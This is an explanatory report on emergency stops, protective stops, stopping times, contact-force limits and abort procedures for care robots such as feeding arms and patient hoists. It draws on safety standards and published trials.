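# Stop buttons and safe abort procedures for AI-controlled robots in care settings

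## What does a stop button on a care robot do?

A care robot physically or socially assists a person who needs care, at home, in a care home or in a hospital. Some care robots feed people, some help them out of bed or steady them as they walk, and others fetch things or keep them company. A growing number run on learned policies, which are trained models that turn camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. All care robots need a way to stop. Most of the rules for stopping robots come from factories, where robots handle objects such as car doors and crates, but a care robot handles a person or works within a few centimetres of one. In this report, "resident" means the person receiving care, wherever they live.

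For example, a man with quadriplegia is eating a meal with the help of a robot arm mounted on his wheelchair. On his phone, he selects a piece of chicken using a joystick that he moves with his mouth. The arm spears the chicken with a fork, moves to where its camera can see his face, and carries the fork in a straight line towards his mouth. He begins to cough when the fork is halfway there.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes this arm, which they developed at the University of Washington with two men who have quadriplegia. The problems it lists include coughing, a resident who no longer wants the bite, food that drops off the fork, and a camera that fails to find the face. One of the men ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. Reflections on his forehead made the software detect faces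 that were not there, until a caregiver put a cap on him. In poor light he did not want the fork to approach by itself, because he did not want it "nearing my eyes".

When he coughs, he can stop the fork by tapping pause in the web app that runs the meal or by pressing a large accessibility button, which the researchers mount within his reach as an emergency stop. The arm's controllers also automatically abort the movement toward his face if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple.

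### The machines

Feeding arms are the oldest kind of care robot still in use. Companies have sold many, but *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lists only two still on the market, Obi and the Neater Eater. Both stand on a table, cost under $10,000 and repeat fixed movements. Research arms such as the Washington arm cost about $50,000 and also have cameras and force sensors.

Lifting and transfer robots help a resident out of bed, up from a chair or into the bath, and bear some or all of the person's weight for part of the move. Walking supports steady someone on their feet. An exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors that assist the joints. ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* (2025) mentions work on versions for care staff as well.

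Mobile helpers drive around the home and fetch or pick up objects. Examples are Care-O-bot 4 and Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with a single arm. Social robots mostly talk, give reminders and keep residents company, with little or no physical contact. Humanoids have a head, a torso and two arms, on wheels or legs. Legs can handle stairs and rough ground but make balance harder. In *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) cite this trade-off to explain why they put their humanoid on wheels.

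The safety standard for this field, ISO 13482, uses broader categories. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the 2014 edition, lists mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. Person carriers transport people around a home or a public building.

### Emergency stop, protective stop and pause

A person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated device, usually a red button, and the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the general standard on emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action be enough to start it. The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. It must override everything else the machine is doing but leave other protective functions intact, such as one that releases a trapped person.

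A protective stop is one that the robot's safety system triggers automatically. Care-O-bot 4 has both emergency and protective stops. According to *Care-O-bot 4 Safety*, it has emergency stop buttons on the front and back of its torso and a third on a wireless remote. Laser scanners in the base scan all around the robot and halt it when an obstacle comes near. A robot can also detect contact once it has happened. The feeding arm built by Jenamani and colleagues compares the measured torque in its joints with the torque predicted by a model of the arm, and treats a mismatch as a collision.

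A pause is a routine halt that the user requests through the normal interface, and the task can continue afterward. When the resident pauses the Washington arm, the app offers him several ways to continue, and he can also take over and steer the arm himself. The man in the five-day trial often did this. Sometimes he let the arm move above the food, paused it there, and controlled the spearing himself.

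Published descriptions use these terms loosely. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a feeding and meal-preparation robot that makes an "emergency stop" when contact forces exceed preset limits. No person triggers this stop, so it is actually a protective stop. Jenamani and colleagues give the resident a button they call an emergency stop, but their appendix on ISO 13482 lists it under protective stops and reserves "emergency stop" for the arm's built-in stop, which only the experimenter can use. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) uses the term "kill button". Comparing two robots therefore requires knowing who or what triggers each stop and what state it leaves the motors in.

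Letting residents use the emergency stop for everything has two drawbacks, even though it is the biggest button and the easiest to understand. First, the button can wear out. MiR's *Emergency stop*, a manual page from a maker of mobile robots, warns that emergency stop buttons are not built for frequent use, and that a worn one may fail to stop the robot when it matters. MiR tells its customers to use the robot's ordinary interface for ordinary stops. Second, an emergency stop ends the task. Somebody has to reset the device and restart the robot, and a resident who cannot move his arms will probably need another person for that. If he has to call the caregiver after every cough during dinner, he may well stop pressing the button.

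### What the motors and brakes do

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, numbered 0, 1 and 2. They differ in whether and when the motors lose power.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. The drive (the electronics that feed current to a motor) shuts down its output, and nothing steers the robot any longer. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its planned path.

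A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors slow the robot down. On many arms, the controller also keeps the robot on its planned path, so a fork heading for a mouth does not swing towards a cheek. Once the robot has stopped, the power goes off and the brakes hold it in place.

A category 2 stop begins the same way, but the power stays on afterwards. The motors produce just enough torque to hold the arm where it is, and the safety system checks that it stays there.

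Robot manuals often instead use the names of the matching drive functions from another standard, IEC 61800-5-2. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* pairs them as follows.

| Stop category | While the robot slows down | Once it stands still | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motors off at once; brakes (if the robot has them) and friction do the work | Motors off, brakes hold | Safe torque off (STO) |
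| 1 | Motors brake under control | Motors off, brakes hold | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | Motors brake under control | Motors on, holding position under monitoring | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

"Safe torque off" guarantees that the motor will not push, but the joint can still move because a motor without torque cannot hold anything up. Where gravity pulls on the load, something else has to hold it. Motion Control Tips, an engineering website, describes the usual companion function, safe brake control, which operates a holding brake whenever the torque goes off. If the current disappears before the brake has gripped, the load sags. Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* therefore has the drive coordinate torque removal with braking in both category 0 and category 1 stops.

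Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, compared three industrial arms and found that the manufacturers' named stops did not exactly match the standard's categories. On one of them, the UR10e from Universal Robots, the red emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its path. This cuts power later than a category 0 stop, which the arm makes only when it detects a fault or exceeds one of its own limits. The "safeguard stop", which an external sensor can trigger, is category 2.

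Manufacturers also leave some of the choice to the buyer. On the arms covered by Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, the integrator can set the emergency stop to STO or SS1 (the default), and the protective stop to STO, SS1 or SS2. STO and SS1 both end with the motors off, so only a protective stop set to SS2 can keep them powered to hold the arm in place.

Lenz and colleagues fitted two emergency stops to their humanoid. The wireless one, which they call the software stop, cuts power to the wheels so that a helper can push the robot away, but keeps the arms and head powered and holding their position. The button on the robot's body disconnects the battery and shuts everything down, including the computer. Stopping each part differently is sensible for a robot that touches people, because an arm may need to hold still while the base rolls freely. The drawback is that someone helping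 a frightened resident has to choose between two buttons.

### Latching and reset

An emergency stop latches, which means it stays in force after the person lets go of the button. ISO requires that no start command have any effect on the halted movements until someone resets the stop. The person must do this intentionally by disengaging the device itself, for instance by twisting the button until it pops out. The reset must not set the machine moving. It only permits a restart, for which someone has to give a separate command.

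Releasing the button and restarting the robot are separate steps because a caregiver who finds the button pressed may release it just to see whether it is stuck. If that alone restarted a feeding robot, the fork would move towards a person who may have moved their head or may still be coughing.

The rules for protective stops are looser. The clause quoted in *Manual reset function*, a thread on an engineers' forum, requires the stop to last until it is safe to restart, but requires a separate manual reset only if the designer's risk assessment calls for one. So a robot that stopped because somebody crossed its path can drive on once the path is clear. Lenz and colleagues modified the software of their robot's arms so that the arms recover on their own from a protective stop, even one that has cut the motor power and engaged the brakes. The arms restart only if nobody has pressed the manual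 emergency stop.

Doosan also lets a person resume the work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, if the buyer has enabled this setting and the arm's tool is inside a zone set aside for working with people. A trained worker would push the arm to tell it to carry on, but a resident with dementia who pushes it probably wants it to stop, so the setting would need careful review before anyone switched it on in a care home.

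### Why the button is only a complement

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. Doosan repeats the point in its manual. The button helps only if someone is watching, notices the danger, understands it, reaches the button and presses it. The harm may already be done by then, and a resident may be unable to complete all these steps.

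In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), the resident steers a Stretch robot through electrical signals from the muscles. The robot's stop button is on its head, where a researcher or caregiver can press it but the resident cannot. During the trial, a steering error brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with the resident's torso, without injury. The researchers credit built-in limits on motor current rather than the stop button. These limits stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, without anyone having to react, and the researchers consider them cautious enough to keep the physical risk low. However, one light contact is little evidence of how the limits would perform in a worse one.

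The feeding robot of Jenamani and colleagues has several such layers. The software accepts a detected head position only within a zone that matches the resident's own range of movement, so a caregiver's face in the background cannot become the target. When the fork enters the mouth, the arm switches to a compliant mode so the resident can push it away with little force. The fork's holder has a deliberate weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the tip in the mouth. A watchdog monitors the sensors and the stop buttons and stops the robot if any of them is missing. The resident and the experimenter each have a stop button in addition to these layers.

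### How reliable is the stop itself?

A stop can fail, so engineers grade the reliability of safety functions like this one with a performance level from a to e, where e is the strictest. The level is based on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which here means a fault that would prevent the stop from working when needed.

Doosan publishes failure rates for the stops on its robot arms. The emergency stop has performance level e, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 35 million hours. The protective stop has level d, with 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 5.6 million hours. Among 1,000 arms in constant use, one emergency stop would fail about every four years, and protective stops would fail about three times every two years. A failed stop button hurts someone only if an emergency arises before anyone discovers the fault.

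These figures apply only to the circuits, starting when someone presses the button or a sensor reports an intrusion. They don't cover events that no sensor recognises, such as a cough. They also exclude needless stops, in which a fault halts the robot. Machine builders regard these stops as safe failures, but they may not be safe for a resident who is halfway between bed and wheelchair.

### Safe states, and how to reach one

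A safe state is a condition of both the robot and the person in which no further harm is expected if nothing more is done. If the Washington arm freezes with the fork between the resident's teeth while he is coughing on a piece of chicken, he is not safe, even though the robot has stopped correctly.

Getting from there to a safe state requires an abort procedure, a planned sequence of movements and checks that can start in the middle of a task. The feeding arm might stop advancing, check the force on the fork, pull the fork back along the path it came in on, and wait at a distance where the resident can cough and turn his head. Backing away is not automatically safe either. Jenamani and colleagues let residents add a "retract" step to the robot's routine by asking for it in plain language, but the software accepts the step only from a limited set of arm positions that the team has tested.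 ISO 13850 does not prohibit such procedures. It allows an emergency stop to start actions other than stopping, and gives reversing a movement as an example.

Most red buttons do something simpler, and their design rests on the assumption that a machine is harmless without power. A machine for which this is true is called fail-passive. The assumption supports ISO's requirement that a decision to press the button should not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer must consider those effects instead, and make sure that the stop halts the hazard without creating new ones. This is usually manageable for a conveyor belt.

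The arm in the dinner scene is a Jaco, made by the Canadian company Kinova, and it is not fail-passive. Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide* lists eating and drinking among the arm's purposes. It also warns that the arm will fall when the power goes off, and instructs users to support its wrist first. The arm weighs 5.4 kilograms and reaches 90 centimetres, and the people who use it are often unable to support anything. In the Washington system, the emergency stop uses software to end the robot's motion, but a flat wheelchair battery would cut the power itself. Another Kinova arm, the Gen3 lite, has no mechanical brakes either. According to Kinova's *Safety directives and warnings*, it falls when the power supply fails, though mechanisms in the joints slow its descent. The assumption that cutting the power makes a robot safe often fails in care work, and the stakes are higher when the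 robot is holding up a resident.

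## How quickly must the robot stop?

No stop is instant, and the robot keeps moving until the stop is complete. Suppose a robot is moving a fork toward a resident's eye. A caregiver has to notice the danger, decide to step in, and reach the button. The signal then has to travel to the motors, and the arm has to slow down.

If the robot holds a constant speed until it begins to brake, the distance it covers is

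x = vT + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, T is the total delay before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. The first term grows in proportion to the speed and the second with its square. A fork that moves at 0.1 m/s and slows at 2 m/s² (an assumed figure) needs only 2.5 mm to brake. A mobile helper driving at 1 m/s needs 250 mm with the same deceleration. For a slow arm, almost all the travel comes from the delay, so stronger brakes would do little for the person at the table.

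### How long people take

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the human part of the delay into perceiving, deciding and moving the hand. Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see. For the hand they use Fitts' law, a formula that predicts how long a reach takes from its distance D and the size S of the target:

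t = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

By Fitts's law, a hand takes about 0.13 seconds to reach a 5 cm button from 10 cm away and about 0.31 seconds from 40 cm away. These estimates set the law's constant, I, at 100 milliseconds, within its range of about 70 to 120 milliseconds.

*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) timed this reach separately. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched a robot repeat a task and hit the stop button on a handheld control unit whenever the robot moved erratically. The reach took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button. It was quicker with a one-inch button than with a half-inch one, and quickest when the button was on the front of the unit.

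If the button is within reach and the person has good use of their hands, reaching for it is a small part of the delay, and surprise adds more. Helander and colleagues report a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a control that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds, which is the better figure for design because a safety measure has to work for slow reactions too. In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels about 20 cm.

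In their own pilot experiment, nine men aged 20 to 60 were faster. They took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s, because they noticed the faster movement sooner. However, they had practised and had been told to watch for exactly this fault. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested less favourable conditions. The robot travelled further before people responded if they were also doing a demanding task, if the light was as low as 10 lux, or if the movement began at the edge of their vision. A caregiver folding laundry in a dim bedroom may face all these conditions at once.

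Beauchamp recommended that robots near people move no faster than 170 mm/s during programming work, unless they have a switch that stops them when the operator lets go. The American standard of the time allowed 250 mm/s, a limit that Helander and colleagues called "clearly arbitrary". The 2025 standard for industrial robot applications still uses that limit for "reduced speed", according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from IBF Solutions, which supplies safety-engineering software. If a person takes 1.42 seconds to respond, the arm travels 355 mm at 250 mm/s, compared with 241 mm at Beauchamp's speed.

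### Why people hesitate

Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer separates a real signal from harmless variation. The observer can miss a dangerous movement or stop a safe one, and making one error rarer makes the other more common. In the theory's standard form, the best threshold for pressing the button is

β = (1 − p)/p × (a + c)/(b + d)

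Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, a is the value of leaving a safe movement alone, and c is the loss from stopping one needlessly. Similarly, b is the loss from missing a dangerous movement, and d is the value of stopping one. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and b + d is 100 times as large as a + c. Then β is about 10, so an ideal observer presses only when what she sees is at least ten times as likely to occur during a dangerous movement as during a safe one. Gathering that much evidence takes time, during which the robot keeps moving.

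In the model, making a needless stop less disruptive also helps, because it lowers the threshold and lets people press earlier. A pause after which the meal continues should therefore get quicker reactions than an emergency stop that someone has to reset.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) gives a timed account of one decision to press a stop button, from a workshop in which dancers moved with robot arms. The woman in charge of one red button already had her hand over it. Twelve seconds into the recording, she shifted her gaze to follow the robot arm down. At 20 seconds, the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at her. The woman pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the end of the robot arm came close to the dancer's thigh. There may have been no reason to stop for much of that time, but she said afterwards that she had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was having a great time.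 She was also unsure whether she had pressed the button properly.

### Older and disabled users

Collins tested nobody over 30, and Helander and colleagues tested nobody over 60, but many residents and many of the spouses who care for them are much older. Arnold, Vantieghem and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related differences in muscle recruitment and reaction-time performance*, link older people's longer reaction times to the muscles that oppose a movement, which tense before the movement begins. Their work did not involve robots, so it gives no figure for the formula, but it suggests that 1.42 seconds could be too short for an 85-year-old, even though that figure already allows for a slow reaction in the Japanese experiment.

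For disabled users, the input device can affect stopping time more than reflexes do. When Nanavati and colleagues timed people choosing a bite of food on a phone or tablet, the median was about 6 seconds by touch, 10 seconds with a mouth joystick and 22 seconds by voice. The man using voice control also could not give commands while chewing. Choosing a bite is harder than pressing one large button, so these are not emergency reaction times. But a resident who can stop the robot only through the phone they use to choose food could still need several seconds.

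### Signal and brakes

After someone presses the button, the robot takes further time to stop, and cutting its power is not necessarily the fastest way to stop it. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes cameras that stop a robot when a worker enters a high-risk zone. The system's designers had allowed 400 milliseconds for a stop that cuts the power. When they instead had the motors hold the robot in its last position, it stopped in less than 86 milliseconds on average. The 400 milliseconds was an estimate rather than a measurement, so the true difference may be smaller.

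The safety settings a buyer uses also affect how quickly the robot stops. The UR10e arm has four safety presets, two of which Svarny and colleagues describe in detail. The least restrictive allows the arm up to 1 second and 2 metres to stop, and the second most restrictive allows 300 milliseconds and 0.3 metres. If an installer leaves the arm on the least restrictive preset, its stopping time could double the total delay when a caregiver reacts quickly.

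### Keeping people at a distance

Factories deal with these delays by putting sensors far enough from the machine that it has stopped before anyone can reach it. The standard for this is ISO 13855, and its traditional formula is

S = KT + C

The minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard is S = K × T + C. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the time from when the sensor triggers until the danger has ended, so it includes no human reaction time. C is the distance a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. If T is 0.2 seconds, the minimum distance for a reaching arm is 400 mm plus C.

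The third edition, from November 2024, changed the formula to S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The approach speeds are the same, and D<sub>DS</sub> is the new name for C, as the trade magazine Controls Drives Automation explains. The added term Z accounts for factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken over time. S must be at least 100 mm. If the reaching speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but the result must be at least 500 mm.

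The new edition also covers hazards that move towards the person, such as mobile robots. The designer adds the distance the machine travels while stopping. Suppose a robot is driving at 500 mm/s and needs 0.1 seconds to process the signal and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly (all assumed figures). It travels 50 mm before braking and 75 mm while braking. In the same 0.4 seconds, a person walking towards it covers 640 mm. The robot therefore has to detect the person at least 765 mm away, before any supplements are added. If the space beside a bed is narrower than that, the robot has to drive more slowly or wait.

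This approach cannot protect a resident whom the robot is supposed to touch. A fork has to reach the mouth, but the standard's minimum distance is 100 mm. With a T of 0.5 seconds, the rule would keep the resident at least 800 mm from a feeding arm that reaches only 900 mm, so the meal could never begin. The rule can still protect a caregiver or visitor who walks into the robot's path. But ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and over and excludes approaches by running, jumping or falling, so it does not cover a resident who falls towards a robot.

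### The stop chain of a feeding arm

Nanavati and colleagues could not protect the resident by keeping the robot arm at a distance, so they built it to move slowly near the face and stop on light contact. They also added a watchdog to monitor it for faults.

A 3.5 mm audio cable, the kind used for headphones, connects the resident's stop button to the laptop that controls the arm. Sixty times a second, a watchdog program checks that the button and the fork's force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button, then sends an "all clear" to the arm's software. If the software receives no "all clear" for 0.5 seconds, or about 30 messages in a row, it stops the arm. A disconnected sensor or a crashed watchdog therefore stops the arm just as a press does. The half-second allowance keeps one late message from interrupting the meal, but it also lets the arm keep moving for up to half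 a second after a fault.

The force limits work separately. The limit is 1 newton while the fork approaches the face, 4 newtons in most other movements, and about 50 newtons when the fork pushes into food, because a lower limit would stop the arm before the fork could pierce a piece of carrot. The 1-newton limit protects the face only if the software correctly identifies which part of the task the arm is performing.

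The trials exposed weaknesses in the stop system. During one meal, the arm made a very large swing that looked unplanned. A researcher pressed the button, but the press did not register, so a colleague had to shut down the control software. The team later replaced the button's worn adapter. At another meal, the resident pressed the button and the arm stopped at once. The wireless force sensor also lost its connection at times, and each time the arm halted for no reason the diner could see.

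The force limit once left the arm stuck after the fork missed the food and stayed pressed against the plate. The high force reading blocked every further movement, including lifting the fork, so researchers had to raise the arm by hand. They later programmed it to lift itself by 1 cm in such cases.

### How far the fork travels

The arm's speed limit when approaching the mouth was initially 0.1 m/s, but the team raised it to 0.12 m/s after the first participant asked for more speed. The table shows how far a fork travels before braking begins, at 0.1 m/s and at the industrial limit of 0.25 m/s.

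| What triggers the stop | Delay | Travel at 0.1 m/s | Travel at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person notices and presses the button | 1.5 s (assumed) | 150 mm | 375 mm |
| The "all clear" stops arriving | 0.5 s (the arm's actual setting) | 50 mm | 125 mm |
| The force check detects contact | 0.01 s (assumed) | 1 mm | 2.5 mm |

The 1.5 seconds is close to the slow reaction time in the Japanese experiment. Braking at the assumed 2 m/s² adds 2.5 mm to each distance at 0.1 m/s and about 16 mm at 0.25 m/s. In the force check, the robot therefore travels farther while braking than during the delay.

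These distances are large compared with the space available. The software plans the robot's other movements around an imaginary wall about 30 cm in front of the face. At 0.1 m/s, a fork that starts its final approach from there reaches the mouth in about 3 seconds, so someone who needs 1.5 seconds to stop it can do so only if the trouble becomes visible in the first half of the approach. If the resident turns his head when the fork is 5 cm away, it touches him half a second later, before an average person in the Japanese experiment would have pressed anything.

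### How hard may a robot press?

Even a fast force check cannot prevent the initial impact. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact depend on the robot's inertia, and that no control system can reduce the initial peak force. Designers can reduce that peak only in advance, by making the robot slower, lighter or softer.

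Industrial robots are subject to limits on contact force and pressure, which ISO 10218-2:2025 adopted from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes contact that pushes a body part away from contact that clamps it. Force limits usually govern contact over a broad area, such as a padded arm, while pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. For the back of the hand, the specification allows 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

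Svarny and colleagues show how such a limit becomes a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the robot's energy of motion. For a hand that cannot move out of the way, this gives

v ≤ F/√(km)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part (75,000 N/m for the hand), and m is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus any load. For the UR10e, whose moving parts weigh about 30 kg, the limit of 280 newtons permits 0.26 m/s. The clamping limit of 140 newtons permits 0.13 m/s.

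The same formula gives a rough estimate for the feeding arm. If all 5.4 kg of the arm moves and it hits a trapped hand at 0.1 m/s, the force peaks at about 45 newtons after about 9 milliseconds. That is well below the limit for the hand but far above the 1 newton at which the software is set to react. In a hard collision, the peak can pass before the software reacts. The peak would be lower on a cheek, which is softer than the back of a hand.

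Calculations like these are only a starting point. Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements and found that padding reduced the force by about 40 per cent when the struck object could move away. In some set-ups, a robot could move up to four times as fast as the specification prescribes and still stay within the force limits. The results also varied with the direction of impact and the category of stop, and the researchers insist on measuring each installation.

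The control system can do more after the first peak, when the danger is that the robot keeps squeezing. A conventional stop that locks the brakes can leave the person clamped. Škerlj and Haddadin instead programmed an arm to check for excessive force 1,000 times a second and respond with one of several reflexes. The arm can, for example, back away from the contact or hold up only its own weight so that the person can push it aside. Switching to a reflex took less than 0.1 milliseconds, over ten thousand times faster than with the standard control software used for comparison.

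### Frail skin and bone

The limits in ISO 10218-2 are for industrial workplaces, and Svarny and colleagues note that researchers dispute some of the values even for those settings. Older skin is thinner and tears more easily, and osteoporosis reduces the force a bone can withstand. A squeeze that would not injure a warehouse worker could tear the skin on an 85-year-old's forearm.

Svarny and colleagues measured collisions using an instrument with a spring and a damping layer chosen to imitate the back of a hand. Their measurements can show whether a robot stays under 140 newtons, but not whether 140 newtons is safe for a frail person. That would take data on older people's skin and bones. Without such data, a care robot that meets the industrial limits has not been shown to be safe for residents.

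Until then, designers can add a margin. As an illustration, halving the force limit would also halve the permitted speed, because the two are proportional, and the UR10e could then move at no more than about 0.07 m/s where it might clamp a hand. For a fork, the right measure is pressure rather than force. One newton spread over a palm is barely noticeable, but on a tine tip of 0.1 square millimetres it produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square millimetre. For a feeding robot, blunt or flexible utensils may protect the resident better than a lower force limit.

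### What a button can prevent

A stop button works against harm that takes several seconds to develop and is visible in advance. A caregiver can stop a mobile helper that is dragging a blanket off the bed, or a lift that has begun to rise with a strap twisted. A resident who starts coughing while a feeding robot's fork is still 20 cm away can stop it in time, if he can reach the button. Automatic limits tend to miss these cases because the forces and distances all stay within the allowed range.

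A stop button cannot prevent a blow from an arm that is already close, or a jab when the resident moves at the last moment. The robot has to protect against these with low speed, low mass and soft surfaces, and with a force check to keep the contact short. A button is also too slow to protect against clamping. The permitted force on the hand halves after half a second, and the people in the Japanese experiment took slightly longer than that on average just to press. A robot that can trap a resident's hand therefore needs to detect the contact and release the hand automatically.

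## When does stopping hurt the person being helped?

A robot that has frozen or lost power cannot move to release a trapped hand. A halt also leaves people in whatever position the robot had reached, such as hanging in a sling or standing on one leg in an exoskeleton, and a power cut can remove their support. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces a list of nine exoskeleton risks from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one of which is a malfunction such as "device stoppage".

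Designers therefore need an abort procedure for each task, and often for each stage of it. Lifting is a good place to begin, because makers of ordinary patient hoists have already worked out how to get a stranded person down.

### Lifting and transfer

When a lift stops partway, the person usually stays raised. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) explains that hospital raising aids lift a patient's full weight slowly, using drives that the load cannot push backwards. If the power fails, such a drive should hold the person at the height they had reached.

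Leaving a person suspended in a stopped lift is safe only for a short time. In its caregiver guide *Patient Lifts*, the FDA warns never to keep anyone hanging in a sling for more than a few minutes, and not to leave the person unattended. A caregiver who finds a frightened resident hanging from a stopped lift will probably want to support the resident's weight by hand, but the FDA warns that this can detach the straps.

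The lift should halt, hold the resident still, then lower them onto the nearest surface that can bear their weight. Cutting the power is riskier on a robot that lifts with jointed arms. The resident's weight can push the arms down before the brakes grip, and a small sag in one joint may let the resident slide out of the robot's hold.

### How patient hoists bring people down

Guldmann's GH3 ceiling hoist has a red strap. According to the company's *Quick Guide*, one pull stops the hoist and a prolonged pull lowers the person. After a stop, the hand control no longer works but the lowering device still does. If there is an electrical failure, a caregiver can lower the person slowly by turning a handle behind the side cover, according to Guldmann's *Trouble Shooting Sheet* (2020).

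Other makers handle emergency lowering differently. On a hoist described in ManualsLib's *Emergency lowering*, the caregiver holds down a red button until the person reaches the desired position. Invacare's Reliant 450 has a stop button, a primary release, and a backup release in case the primary one fails or is out of reach. To use the backup, according to Invacare's *Secondary Emergency Release; Performing An Emergency Stop*, the caregiver must pull up on a grip while pushing down on the boom.

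Manually lowering a failed lift can be very slow. BestCare's *How do I lower the patient down if the lift quits working* describes a knob that lowers the person by a fraction of an inch per turn. If each turn takes three seconds and lowers the person a quarter of an inch (both assumed), lowering them 16 inches (about 40 cm) takes more than 60 turns and about three minutes. That is most of the few minutes the FDA allows, so the caregiver has to be nearby when the lift fails.

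ISO 10535, the international standard for patient hoists, now requires an emergency lowering device on mobile hoists and on hoists that raise people to a standing position. BSI's *Assistive products* (2021), the British edition, lists this requirement among the main changes since 2006. The new edition also covers hoists with robotic features, which ISO's *Assistive products* (2021), the final draft of the standard, defines as hoists that combine information and communication technology, sensing with controlled movement, and autonomy.

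A mobile hoist that drives itself is still a mobile hoist, so it should need an emergency lowering device too. A humanoid that lifts people in its arms is harder to classify. Its designers could still test it under what the draft calls a "single-fault condition", in which a single protective measure is defective or a single abnormal condition is present. They would check whether the caregivers on duty can still get the resident down when one thing, such as the battery or the handset, is broken.

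### Brakes that nobody can release

The brakes that keep an unpowered robot arm from dropping a resident can also trap the resident. If nobody can release the brakes by hand, the resident has to stay in the robot's arms until the power comes back or a technician arrives.

A release lever that simply frees the brake would drop the person, so it has to lower them gradually, as the handles and knobs on hoists do. A hoist needs only one such mechanism because it lifts in one direction. A robot arm often has six or seven joints, each with its own brake, and freeing them one at a time could tip the resident sideways. A small reserve battery that powers only a slow, rehearsed descent may be more practical for these arms, with a manual release as a last resort.

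If the robot's wheels lock when the power fails, caregivers cannot roll the resident back over the bed. The wireless stop on Lenz and colleagues' humanoid frees the wheels while the arms stay powered. This is the right combination for carrying a person across a room, but not on a slope, where the robot could roll.

### From bed to chair

The table shows the stages of one transfer by a battery-powered mobile robot with a sling. In this example, the lift holds its position without power and has a manual release, and caregivers can disengage the wheel motors and push the base.

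| Phase | Nearest supported position | What should follow a stop | If the battery dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sling on, weight still on the mattress | Bed | Stay put | Unhook the sling |
| 2. Test lift of about 5 cm | Bed | Lower again | Release by hand onto the bed |
| 3. Rising until clear of the bed | Bed | Halt, then lower | Release by hand onto the bed |
| 4. Crossing, nearer the bed | Bed | Halt, then return and lower | Push back to the bed, then release by hand |
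| 5. Crossing, nearer the chair | Chair | Halt, then continue and lower | Push on to the chair, then release by hand |
| 6. Lowering into the chair | Chair | Halt if something is in the way, otherwise finish | Release by hand into the chair |
| 7. Seated, sling still attached | Chair | Stay put; the base must not drive off | Unhook the sling |

Phase 2 follows FDA guidance, which tells caregivers to raise the person two inches (5 cm) and then check the straps, the spread of the weight, and whether the person could slide or tip. It also tells them to ask whether the person is comfortable and look for non-verbal signs of discomfort. The lift is easiest to abort at this point because the person is still just above the mattress. A robot could check automatically that the straps carry equal loads, but a caregiver is better placed to notice a grimace.

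The point after which finishing is safer than going back lies between phases 4 and 5. Suppose the bed and chair are a distance L apart and the resident is a distance s from the bed. If each metre carries a risk r<sub>b</sub> on the way back and r<sub>f</sub> on the way forward, returning is safer as long as

s < L × r<sub>f</sub>/(r<sub>b</sub> + r<sub>f</sub>)

If going forward and going back are equally risky per metre, the turning point is halfway between the bed and the chair. If they are 1.5 m apart and going forward is twice as risky, perhaps because nobody has checked the wheelchair's brakes, the turning point moves to 1 m from the bed. Nobody has reliable values for these risks, so the formula mainly shows which way the point should shift. Designers should fix the point before the transfer starts, because a caregiver has no time to weigh the risks in an emergency.

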